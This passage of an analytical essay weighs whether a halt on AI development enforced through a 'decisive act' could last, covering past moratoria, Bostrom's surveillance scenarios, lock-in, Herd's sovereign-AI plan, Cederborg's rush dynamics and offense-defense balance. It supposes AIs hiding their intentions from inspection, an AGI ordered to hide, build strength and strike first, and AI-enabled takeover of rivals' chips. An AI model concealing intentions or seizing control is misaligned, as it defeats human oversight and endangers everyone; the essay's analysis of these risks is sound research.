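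Barnett's other concern is that training is getting cheaper. Using Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, he calculates that 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training at that amount, which cost about $1 million in 2023. GPT-4 used far more without reaching human level, so his estimate concerns what may become possible. Barnett also considers a ban that raises the cost of making chips elevenfold. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and if hardware kept improving at that rate, it would offset the increase in seven to ten years.

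Better methods would be harder to stop. Barnett thinks they come mostly from small experiments and ideas researchers post online, so a halt would need police to suppress what most people regard as free speech. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument. The University of Chicago review of past advances found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop, so controls on big clusters would slow research without censorship. But they would not stop it, and Barnett's conclusion is about halts lasting many decades. He admits this conclusion is uncertain and depends on how well countries can cooperate.

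### Halts that lapsed and halts that hardened

Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He draws on the history of earlier moratoria.

Some moratoriums ended quickly. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, but later resumed them under safety rules. The American government's 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended, as did a partial 2013 moratorium on genetic screening.

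Other moratoriums became bans. Many countries still forbid human cloning and changes to the genes that people pass on to their children. Barnett also includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made permanent in 1963. That example fits less neatly than he suggests, because the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961 and tested the largest bomb in history before signing the treaty. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident fits better. The government meant it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

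With so few cases, any explanation of the difference is guesswork, but demand for the technology and agreement about its safety both seem to matter. Recombinant DNA was enormously useful, and scientists could agree on containment measures that made most of the work acceptable. Few people wanted to clone a human, and nobody had an accepted way of showing that it was safe. AI is commercially valuable, like recombinant DNA, but it lacks an accepted safety test, like human cloning, so these cases don't show whether a halt on AI would last.

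Barnett expects that a halt would be extended by default, since an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination. He doubts that companies required to prove a new system safe could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Chips would also pile up or improve during a halt, so lifting it would cause a sudden jump in capability, and people would fear that jump more the longer they waited. An owner that had melted the world's chips would have less of this problem.

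The decision to lift a halt might not follow the evidence. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the same debate, predicted that the decision would become a culture-war issue almost unconnected to the state of safety research.

### Would states give up the halt first?

A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that people and states would almost certainly rather abandon a halt than accept tyranny. The commenter found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to total surveillance, or submitting to other states that demanded it. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China were among the most influential states of the last century.

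In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander agreed with the commenter and expected any pause to be temporary. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that even a public that dislikes AI won't support a ban that interferes with its laptops and gaming computers. When he changed the settings of an online forecasting tool to severely limit everyone's computing power, the latest date he could get for runaway AI progress was 2070, instead of 2040.

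If they are right, the world escapes a police state because enforcement collapses, so the halt has only postponed the competition. Their reply also depends on states being free to leave, as a country can leave a treaty when the inspections become unbearable. No country could leave the control of an owner whose machines can reach every chip on Earth. Enforcement might therefore be harder to abandon after a decisive act than under the treaties Alexander had in mind, and tyranny more likely.

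Others think a halt can achieve its purpose long before the choice arises. The commenter thought that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause came from temporary pauses. Semafor reported in July 2026 that a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed a temporary pause by the United States and China in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo said that his group was "not exactly de-growthers" but that people had to avoid the risks of AI to enjoy its benefits. Barnett argued against indefinite pauses and had no firm view on brief ones, though he warned that, as in Germany, those who ask for a brief halt don't control how long it lasts.

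A third possibility is a long halt with neither collapse nor tyranny. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) points out that bans or severe regulation have sometimes stopped one industry while the rest of society carried on. Someone in 1978 would have been surprised to hear that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023, yet the halt did not require a police state. Alexander makes a similar point about California, which has nearly banned new houses.

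These cases show that ordinary bureaucracy can hold back a valuable technology for decades. But power stations are easier to control than AI, because nobody can build one in secret and their price does not fall by three-quarters every year. American regulators also did not need to stop France or China from building reactors, whereas an AI halt fails if one determined country ignores it.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

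Nick Bostrom had already asked, for technology in general, when extreme control might be necessary. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

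- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably prevent an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

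He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The protection the world needs depends on who can use the dangerous technology. If only a few states can, and each is tempted to use it before the others, strong global governance may be enough. Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible example, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to someone more reckless. If almost anyone can use the technology, states also need preventive policing that catches people while they are still preparing to use it.

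As long as a dangerous training run needs a vast data centre, governments mainly have to control each other. If better methods make such a run possible on a few chips, governments will also have to control individuals, and agreements between states will no longer be enough.

Bostrom illustrates the most intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag around the neck that continuously uploads video and sound. AI systems flag suspicious activity, and officers review it and send police or a drone if necessary. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He is describing what stability might require, and does not recommend it.

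The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual. That would be over 8,000 people today. He roughly estimates that halving their number would cut the danger from easily used weapons by only 5% to 10%, since the remaining half might still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. The objection is even weaker for misaligned AI, which a careless builder could create without meaning any harm.

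The same essay questions whether technological development has to continue. Stopping it would avoid the black ball, but someone would have to enforce the stop, so for AI this objection brings back the problem it was meant to remove.

Bostrom grants that widespread surveillance and world government carry serious dangers. Better surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority persecute people who live in unpopular ways. People who know that everything they do is recorded may become timid and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, political progress might end, because the government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the protection is worth these risks, but he gives a reason that should count in its favour.

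Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower dominant enough to impose stability on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be satisfactory. The owner of a limited AI would be in this position. But he also suggests that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in a time of relative calm might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a more dangerous one from being started in a crisis. He admits that even a system on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could switch on. An owner that had just seized control of the world's chips would be building its system during a crisis, with little time for safeguards.

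### What else the power could do

Control over AI could be abused long before anyone wore a tag. In the comments under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a reader asked Barten how an enforcement system could prevent misaligned AI indefinitely without also being useful for stifling dissidents or seizing other people's resources. The reader couldn't think of such a system. Democracies divide power because they assume officials will misuse it, and the reader did not see how that caution could survive in a regime strong enough to prevent rebellion for centuries.

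Barten replied that he was proposing ordinary regulation. It would stop some industries and researchers from doing things they would like to do, as regulation commonly does, but companies that could prove their AGI safe would still be free to build it. He expected people to keep their democracies and freedom of expression.

Barten's answer is convincing as long as only large clusters are dangerous, because tracking them would intrude on ordinary life about as much as tracking uranium does. It weakens as smaller machines become dangerous, since even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, would not monitor home computers. Barten's ordinary regulation therefore depends on an exit arriving before home computers become dangerous.

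Another commenter doubted that anyone able to carry out a decisive act would stop at one. A defender of the idea replied that a minimal act is meant to give developers a concrete plan, so that they don't hand the future over to an AI and hope for the best. That explains why the AI's task would be limited, but it doesn't limit the people who give the AI its tasks, who would still have the system afterward and could give it another task.

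AI might also weaken an old check on rulers' power, their need for soldiers, officials and police who will obey them. Quintin Pope, another participant in the pause debate, warned that AI systems may be more loyal servants than people, and that they make it easier to turn money and political power into capable labour. He opposed rules that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises the same worry about safety measures that give a "good" AI more control, reduce competition between AI companies, or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few. The author accepts some restrictions but would not call a future good if a small group of unelected people controlled it, even if everyone were materially well off.

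### Could any institution last that long?

The reader who challenged Barten also pointed out that the enforcing society would have to be far more stable than any state so far. Dynasties die out, constitutions lapse, and officials stop believing in the purpose of their jobs. By the finite-sum test, an institution with a steady yearly chance of collapse is certain to fail eventually, and nothing in political history suggests that this chance shrinks towards zero.

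Some researchers think that advanced AI could change this. They use the term "lock-in" for when a society becomes stable for an extremely long time. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could lock in societies for billions of years, admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy". It relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, with no in-depth technical report to support it. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman then set out a fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022).

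Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the usual causes of institutional change one at a time. Founders' intentions fade or become ambiguous, but an institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many digital copies and correct errors by comparing them. If a new situation raised doubts about what the founders meant, it could restart a stored copy of an early AI and consult it. Staff age, die and change their minds, but an AI workforce could be restored from the same saved AIs indefinitely. Outsiders can overthrow a government, but not easily one with overwhelming economic and military power. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, though they claim only that this would be technically feasible.

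The argument that such control could last depends on AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. The owner of a limited AI would not have such systems at first, because it chose a limited AI when nobody knew how to build them. In the first decades, enforcement would therefore depend heavily on people and be as fragile as other human institutions. By the time enforcement could become permanent, the owner would have much of the knowledge that the halt was supposed to give people time to find. The owner might keep the controls anyway, either because others could still build AI carelessly or because it enjoyed the power.

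If citizens, courts or member states can dismantle the regime, they may do so too early because of impatience or a change of government. But if nobody can, it can't be corrected when it forbids too much, serves its owner's interests, or enforces a rule that has lost its purpose. Barnett adds that a stable regime might over centuries come to see technological stagnation as natural and never lift the ban, though he doesn't consider this very plausible. He is more concerned that habits formed under the regime would outlast it. East Germans, for example, remain substantially more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification.

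Bostrom suggests a partial way out, which he calls structured transparency. A surveillance system would need permission from several independent parties before it could act, and each official would see only the information he or she legitimately needs. How well this works depends on the voting rule. Suppose seven people vote on whether the system may act. In any year, each independently has a 5% chance of supporting an abuse and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to act against a real threat.

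| Votes needed to act | Yearly chance of abuse | Yearly chance of failing to stop a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| One of seven | 30% | Almost none |
| Four of seven | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Seven of seven | Almost none | 30% |

A majority rule makes both errors rare, so the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. The draft treaty's council is closer to the bottom row, because the United States and China must agree before anyone acts.

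The weakness is the assumption that the keyholders act independently. If a single cause, such as a panic, an ideology or a flaw in the AI that advises them all, has a 1% chance each year of swaying all seven together, the chance of abuse becomes about fifty times higher. Over fifty years it reaches roughly 40%. Keyholders who all work for the owner of a decisive AI, or who all owe their positions to it, would be far from independent.

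### What everyone goes without

Even a halt that nobody abused would mean giving up large benefits. Barnett cites economic models in which AI makes people several orders of magnitude richer, and he expects it to speed up cures for ageing and disease. Bostrom argued in an earlier essay that such losses matter little next to the whole future of civilisation, and that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point.

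Barnett replies that this conclusion depends on several doubtful assumptions all being true. Two settled galaxies must be exactly twice as good as one, people alive today must be replaceable without moral loss, the distant future must count as much as the present, and delay must not change the value of the eventual civilisation. He finds the last assumption especially weak, because if human values are as fragile as people who worry about AI believe, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin them too.

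The trade-off between delay and risk is very different for someone who counts only the people alive now. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, much too generously, that a safe AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a thirty-year halt would have to cut it by about 22. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, so even a halt that removed the whole danger would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about 27 years. Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is the likely result, could justify a much longer one. Waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths than this calculation assumes, because AI would not abolish death overnight and a halt could exempt specialised medical systems, as the draft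 treaty does.

Halting AI development has its own dangers. Alexander thinks that without AI there is a better than even chance that within a hundred years people will either be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or living in societies in steep decline. If that danger were spread evenly over the century, a halt of about thirty years would expose people to roughly a 19% risk, nearly as much as the AI risk the halt was meant to remove. But he expects these threats to take a few generations to become critical, which would make the first decades of a halt much safer than later ones. He therefore supports short, carefully designed pauses.

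## Could the time or the lead gained make control unnecessary?

Each extra year of control leads to more deaths, exposes people to other dangers and gives those in charge another opportunity to abuse their power. The owner of a limited AI therefore needs a way to stop policing everyone else. The owner might hope to use the time gained to solve alignment, or to use the lead to grow so rich and well defended that a latecomer's AI could do little harm.

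### What happens when control ends

Suppose researchers solve alignment during a halt, and the owner then lets everyone build AI again. If safe AI still costs more than unsafe AI, developers who skip the safety work regain their advantage. In the earlier example, the cost of a training run falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, a safe method that doubles the cost puts its users about six months behind a careless rival with the same budget. A tenfold increase puts them 1.6 years behind, and a hundredfold increase more than three years. Yudkowsky feared that a careless laboratory might need only six months to catch up and destroy the world.

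If control is lifted, safe AI must therefore be competitive again, as Christiano demands, unless somebody can still stop unsafe projects. A halt should make this easier, because researchers could spend years reducing the overhead of safety while nobody was racing them. But they would have to reduce it almost to zero, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

If aligning an AI took no extra money, time or effort, developers would gain nothing by skipping safety, so the competitive pressure would be gone. Some danger would remain, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly would also obey an owner who wanted to kill people.

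### Faster researchers, or better ones

Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers, running at 10,000 times normal speed, would make the yearly risk of enforcement failing almost irrelevant. If alignment would take such a team a thousand years at normal speed, they would finish in about five weeks, and a 2% yearly risk comes to only 0.2% over that time. Uploading also appeals to some people because it doesn't require attacking anyone. A developer with a few months' lead could start the researchers running while its rivals carried on as before.

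The speed helps only with work the researchers can do in their heads or on small computers. If they have to train a large model to test an idea, the training takes as long as it would for anyone, and a one-month run would feel to them like more than 800 years. They could prove theorems in the meantime, but Arbital's example doesn't specify how much of alignment consists of theorems. The researchers also need many chips to run on, so an owner who melted the world's GPUs would have to spare its own. Nobody has uploaded a person, so the limited AI would have to invent the technology first.

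Human enhancement would make researchers more capable rather than faster. Some former supporters of AI-enabled decisive acts now prefer enhancement, combined with an international ban on dangerous AI, because they doubt that unenhanced people can solve alignment. If enhancement means choosing the genes of embryos, the ban must last about thirty years, until the children have grown up and learned the subject. If enforcement had a constant 2% risk of failing each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting that long. The enhanced generation would then still have to solve alignment, and would have to share the goals of the people who waited for it.

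### Handing control to an AI with good values

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, has proposed an exit that doesn't depend on making safe methods cheap. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he expects the first AGIs to follow human orders. He thinks obedience is easier to build than good values, lets people correct mistakes as they go, and suits the sort of people who run AGI projects, who like power. He hopes that the first people to control such systems will then take these steps:

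1. They declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI, and promise to share the benefits of their own systems broadly so that other governments will join, at least on paper.
2. They use their AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.
3. They use the same obedient AGI to work out how to give an AI good values.
4. They launch a sovereign AI with those values, before someone vicious gets hold of the obedient one and creates a permanent dictatorship.

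The last step transfers the job of enforcement from the owner to the sovereign AI, which has to keep others from building a dangerous AI or defeat any that they build. It might do this far better than people could, since it would not retire, lose interest or fall out with its allies. The world would face the single risk of launching the wrong AI instead of a yearly risk that enforcement fails.

A critic commenting on Herd's essay worries about that risk because nobody could reverse a launch that went wrong. The critic argues that the world is too unpredictable to foresee all the consequences, just as nobody at the start of the industrial revolution foresaw climate change. People also disagree about which values are right. The critic would like any aligned superintelligence to block unsafe ones, and sees no difficulty if the public supports this. But if the public opposes it, the AI must either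 fight the people it is meant to serve or let the unsafe project continue.

Herd wants the sovereign AI because he doesn't think several obedient AGIs could coexist for long. A few governments might manage it for a time, as the nuclear powers have, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. As more people obtain an AGI that can improve itself, he expects somebody to tell theirs to hide, build up its strength and strike first. If each holder had a 1% chance each year of giving that order, the chance that somebody would give it would be about 9% a year with nine holders and 26% with thirty.

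The start of the sequence looks harder than the end. Herd thinks that if AI improves fairly slowly, an early AGI could not melt the world's chips. Its owners would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects and then watch for new ones, and a failed attempt could lead to nuclear war. A commenter saw a contradiction, because a decisive act is a first attack and so is feasible if the first attacker usually wins. Herd agreed that both require the same abilities, but answered that the act could still be bloody and that decent people would hesitate longer than ruthless ones. He hopes leaders will come to their senses once they have spoken to a superhuman AI, but he offers no evidence that they would and asks readers to help him work out how likely it is.

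### Pressure from inside

Herd's sequence assumes that whoever holds the power will wait until the sovereign AI is ready. Thomas Cederborg doubts this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024). He studies whether an AI that successfully pursued a proposed goal would produce a good world, which he calls alignment target analysis. He argues that a group with no outside rivals might still rush, because its members could become each other's rivals.

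To make the point as strong as possible, he assumes that almost everything else goes well. A project enhances a group of people over and over, and gives each new version of the treatment to only a quarter of them, in case it has side effects. The group then builds a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time. The AI removes all danger from competing projects without even interfering with them. It keeps everybody calm and sane, and it guarantees that any AI they build later will pursue exactly the goal they choose. By majority vote, the group can launch a sovereign AI, or take the vote away from members whose enhancement has gone wrong. The trouble then develops as follows:

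1. The group already has a popular plan for a sovereign AI, in which nobody has found a serious flaw. They intend to go on enhancing themselves and study the plan at length before deciding.
2. The most recently enhanced members realise that the treatment has changed their values. Cederborg's example is that they now find any technical plan with certain weaknesses bad in itself, even where failure would be harmless and trial and error would be fun.
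3. The others might discover this at any time and take away their vote. The newest members would then lose all influence over the details of the sovereign AI, such as how it settles disagreements or who can switch it off.
4. They therefore have a reason to launch the existing plan now, before anyone has examined it properly.
5. They may well persuade the rest. They are the most capable people in the group, and they can argue truthfully that waiting is dangerous, since the next treatment might produce someone with alien values who hides them.

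Cederborg accepts that the group might confess instead. Its choice depends on how much it fears a flaw in the plan and how much it fears losing control. In a simple model, the plan has a disastrous hidden flaw with probability f, and the others find the group out with probability r if it waits. The group scores the outcome it wants as 1, a disaster as 0, and a future run by the others as v. If waiting would allow the group to find and repair any flaw, launching now has an expected score of 1 − f, and waiting has an expected score of 1 − r(1 − v). The group does better by launching if f is smaller than r(1 − v).

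With invented figures of 90% for r and 0.8 for v, they would accept up to an 18% chance of disaster to keep control, even though they think the others' future would be nearly as good as their own. If they scored a disaster at −1, making it as bad as their preferred outcome is good, they would accept up to 9%. Finding a serious flaw in advance would raise f and might persuade them to give up control, so Cederborg wants people to start analysing such plans now.

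Cederborg's evidence that flaws stay hidden comes from a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He points out that the most recently published version, which settles disagreements through a kind of parliament, gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and most of all to those who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible. He thinks the result would be far worse than extinction. The problem went unnoticed for many years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

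Cederborg argues that people clever enough to build the limited AI might still miss such a flaw. Putting a man on the moon, for example, takes different skills from predicting what the moon programme will do to society. The best critic among a few enhanced people may also be worse than the best among billions of ordinary ones, especially under pressure. This seems right for modest enhancement but less convincing for uploads who have unlimited time, since only the rush keeps them from using it.

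The scenario is very specific, and Cederborg grants that every added detail makes it less likely. He replies that anybody who thinks the analysis can safely wait must rule out every scenario of this kind. That asks too much of them, because people could defend almost any neglected precaution in the same way. One carefully built scenario shows that outside security doesn't guarantee patience, but not how often patience would fail.

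His other example is much more general, because it requires no uploads or hidden changes in values. Suppose a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI, which will launch a sovereign AI only if two thirds of them vote for it. A sufficient majority favours one goal, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the majority has 70% of the vote and loses one percentage point a year, it will fall below two thirds in three years and four months. It has to launch the AI it wants before then, whether or not anyone understands that AI well. Among uploads living 10,000 times faster than normal, the same shift would take about three hours of ordinary time.

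The same pressure can appear wherever people share an irreversible decision, disagree about it, and expect the balance between them to shift. Changing the voting threshold doesn't help, because whichever group is about to fall below the new threshold still has a deadline to act. The people sharing the decision could instead build the limited AI to refuse every launch for a fixed period, or to protect certain interests of every faction, whichever one wins. They would have to agree on this before anyone knew which faction would lose by waiting.

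A faction in this position doesn't need a cheap or highly capable AI, because no outside rival can threaten it. It only needs to launch before the other side can stop it. So a decisive act could remove all need for competitiveness, as it does by assumption in Cederborg's scenario, and still leave people with a reason to cut corners on safety.

### A lead that no latecomer could threaten

Barten claimed that a safe AI can't protect the world from an unsafe one built later. A commenter under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* replied that it can, unless the "aligned" AI is actually badly misaligned. The commenter argued that an AI people can trust to do research and run factories and security forces could advance to the limits of technology and build an industry from unclaimed resources in space. Anyone who built a hostile AI afterwards would have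 too few resources to compete, even with equally good technology.

The commenter replies that physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation could block engineered diseases. A very rich defender could find any software weakness that a poor attacker could find, and find it first. It could also meet each nuclear missile with millions of drones and interceptors. People could live far apart in space and keep back-up copies of their minds. The commenter adds that none of this would violate any state's sovereignty, although it might break the Outer Space Treaty unless governments revised the treaty.

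Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) how such a lead might arise. For most of recent history, output has grown at a fairly constant rate, so a country twice as rich as another stays twice as rich. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output, and growth speeds up. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how quickly growth accelerates. Under this formula, the larger economy grows faster, so its lead keeps widening.

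Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output, the rest of the world starts with 40, and the two don't trade. Time runs from 0 to 1, when the formula makes the larger bloc's output infinite. At time 0.9 the larger bloc produces 600 units and the others 100, so its share has risen from 60% to 86%. At time 0.99 its share is 98%. Real growth would run into physical limits before time 1, and Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth greatly.

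A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else this way, because other countries could do the same to a smaller leader by trading among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the country past half, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

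The lead might not last, because other countries can copy what the leader invents. Forethought is least sure about this part. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and the robots those factories built would be abroad too. Stopping this would take a large, well-coordinated government effort, which would itself be a form of control, though over the leader's own exports and secrets rather than everyone's computers.

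A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected far fewer leaks once AIs did the research, since nobody can bribe or recruit an employee if no human knows the secret. They thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it was years, or perhaps only months, ahead and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. A decisive act could help if it left other countries unable to attack.

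Copying would also let others catch up in the end, because technology presumably has limits and the leader would stop when it reached them. Forethought answers that the leader should claim resources while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took the rest would control over 99.9% of the energy, and would keep that advantage after everybody had the same technology. If others rushed into space at the same time, the leader might get no more than its share of world output, but after a decisive act the others might be unable to do so.

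How far ahead the owner could get depends on how quickly its industry can reproduce itself. Forethought estimates that robots and factories would double in number about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, if rivals needed five years to return and their industry stood still meanwhile, the owner would be 32 times ahead. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build, which he found could double in weeks. If all industry could grow that fast, a thousandfold lead would take ten doublings, or well under a year. Binder studied only energy production and assumed abundant robot labour, so his result is closer to a lower limit on the doubling time than a forecast.

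With a lead this large, a safe AI could compete without being as efficient as an unsafe one. If a safe AI needs ten times the resources of an unsafe one to do the same work, an owner with a thousandfold advantage in resources can still do a hundred times as much work as its rival. The owner could keep using the less efficient AI forever without restricting what anyone else builds.

But a limited AI can't produce this lead, because running and defending a growing industry throughout the solar system is far from a single bounded task. The owner would first have to use the time gained to make a general AI that it could trust, even if that AI was expensive. The commenter who answered Barten recognises this, and says that the need for a ban after AGI comes almost entirely from failures of technical alignment. The industrial lead would therefore spare the owner from having to make aligned AI cheap,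 but it wouldn't help someone who hasn't solved alignment at all.

Barten replied that people would fear an AI more powerful than themselves, even if its makers called it aligned, and would want to rein it in. An AI that obeyed the public would then have to wait, perhaps for a long time, before expanding. He also thought an AI might be able to take over the world without being able to build an industry in space. The commenter conceded that growth this fast would be frightening, since it could soon give one country the power to disarm the others. Each country would have to either expand quickly or trust the others' promises to hold back. That looks very much like a race, so a developer relying on its lead needs either a decisive act or a firm agreement before it starts.

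### What could defeat a large lead

Whether resources buy safety depends on how wars between advanced AIs would go. Eli Tyre sets out the possibilities in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, where he asks when it is necessary to stop a hostile AI before anyone builds it. His answer turns on three conditions:

- Attacking is easier than defending.
- Intelligence matters more than resources, so a slightly smarter side can beat a much richer one.
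- The attack costs little to prepare, or an attacker can prepare it quietly.

He argues that a preventive act is necessary if some way of fighting meets the last condition and at least one of the other two. Nuclear weapons are much better for attack than for defence, but making them takes scarce uranium and a large effort, so governments have been able to limit how many countries have them. A ban would be hopeless if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of metal, some glass and an electric current.

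Tyre's conditions apply just as well to an owner who already has an enormous lead:

| Way of fighting | Attack is cheap or easy to hide | Attack is costly and visible |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier, and resources matter more than intelligence | The lead is enough | The lead is enough |
| Intelligence matters more than resources | Owner must keep its AI smarter than any newcomer's, or keep newcomers out | Owner can ban the weapon and watch for it |
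| Attack is easier than defence | Owner must find every attacker before the attack | Owner can ban the weapon and watch for it |

Whether a large lead in resources removes the need for competitive AI depends on how well intelligence can substitute for resources, and Tyre supposes that this differs from one kind of conflict to another. As a simple model, let a side's strength be its resources multiplied by its intelligence raised to the power a. If a is 1, a newcomer needs an AI a thousand times as intelligent to overcome a thousandfold lead in resources. If a is 2, it needs one about 32 times as intelligent, and if a is 10, one twice as intelligent is enough. In that last case, the side with more resources would still have to stay near the frontier of AI research despite its huge industry, and its safe AI would have to perform about as well as the best unsafe one.

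Tyre believes all three conditions will probably hold, because the attacker chooses how to fight. If defence is easier than attack in nine domains of warfare and harder in the tenth, a competent attacker will use the tenth. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this the single domain theorem. It states that if the attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defences in the other domains are useless. This is nearly true by definition, so the disagreement is about whether such a domain exists.

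Barten and Martin, who wrote part of their essay with the help of AI, estimate that attackers currently have a strong advantage with biological weapons and a moderate one in hacking. They find the balance in other domains unclear or dependent on circumstances, and they call all these estimates speculative. According to the industrial-lead argument, the owner could counter the attackers' advantages because it can afford defences such as sterilisation and barriers. But those defences would have to protect everyone. An owner with settlements in space might survive an engineered plague that killed most people on Earth, but few would say the danger had ended.

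Barten and Martin add that a defensive AI under human control has to obey the law, while a hostile one can steal money, break into computers and manipulate people. A private security company could protect only its clients' systems, and a police force could act only after a crime and inside its own territory. An army could act abroad but would risk war. But the defender might have advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities. Herd commented that defences like these would work against AGI but not against a truly superhuman AI, and would gain months to years.

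Past wars give Tyre's pessimism only partial support. A reader pointed out to him that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it quickly. German submarines dominated the Atlantic for a while in the First World War without winning the war. Tyre suggests that attackers usually want to take something rather than destroy everyone, and that people tend not to remember conflicts in which one side has a crushing advantage, because they end too quickly or never become wars. He says he is uncertain.

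*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* discusses another reason for calm, from the writer Tabarrok. Whoever invents a powerful new weapon must expect others to copy it, and so has a strong incentive to find a defence as well. This argument works less well for AI. A hostile AI that released a deadly virus would not need protection from it, so it would have no reason to develop a vaccine.

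### New technology, new risks

Even if defence has the advantage when the first research-capable AIs appear, and the owner's lead makes everyone safe, Tyre thinks this wouldn't last, because each generation of AI will unlock new technology within a few months, "re-rolling the dice" on all three conditions. Armoured knights dominated battlefields until longbows and firearms arrived, and nuclear-armed submarines are safe only while nobody can find them.

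If each generation had an independent 5% chance of making a cheap and decisive attack possible, such an attack would more likely than not exist after fourteen generations, or seven years if a new generation arrived every six months. A constant chance fails the finite-sum test, as constant enforcement risk does, and the owner would have gained nothing lasting from its lead.

The chance may not stay steady, though. There may be only so many weapons to discover, and the owner would discover them first. Tyre himself notes in a footnote that superintelligent opponents might foresee the whole sequence of weapons and counter-weapons and build only the ones that matter at the end. An owner that reached the end of that sequence first would know whether any attack remained that it could not block. If none did, the chance would fall to zero, whatever newcomers built.

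If one did remain, the owner would have to keep others from using it. The commenter who answered Barten considers the extreme case of vacuum collapse, a method of destroying space itself that a small group could use against a vast civilisation. He expects the richer civilisation to find the method first and, if it couldn't agree on a treaty, to enforce a ban safely. Enforcement would still be needed, though perhaps against only one weapon and by someone far stronger than those being watched. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* reaches a harsher conclusion about a coalition of the United States and China in a world where attack has the advantage. After seizing the AI supply chain, the coalition would have to keep controlling it to make sure that nobody ever built an unauthorised superintelligence.

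For a lead to end the pressure altogether, then, several things would have to be true:

- The owner has solved alignment well enough to trust an AI with research, industry and defence, though the method may be expensive.
- The owner's factories and robots multiply fast enough to put it far ahead before rivals return, and it then claims resources that others can't later match.
- Resources can make up for intelligence, so that a newcomer with a slightly smarter AI doesn't overturn the lead.
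- No cheap or hidden attack can defeat the owner's defences, at any level of technology that anyone will reach, and those defences protect everyone.
- The people who share control of the AI don't hurry it for fear of losing power to each other.

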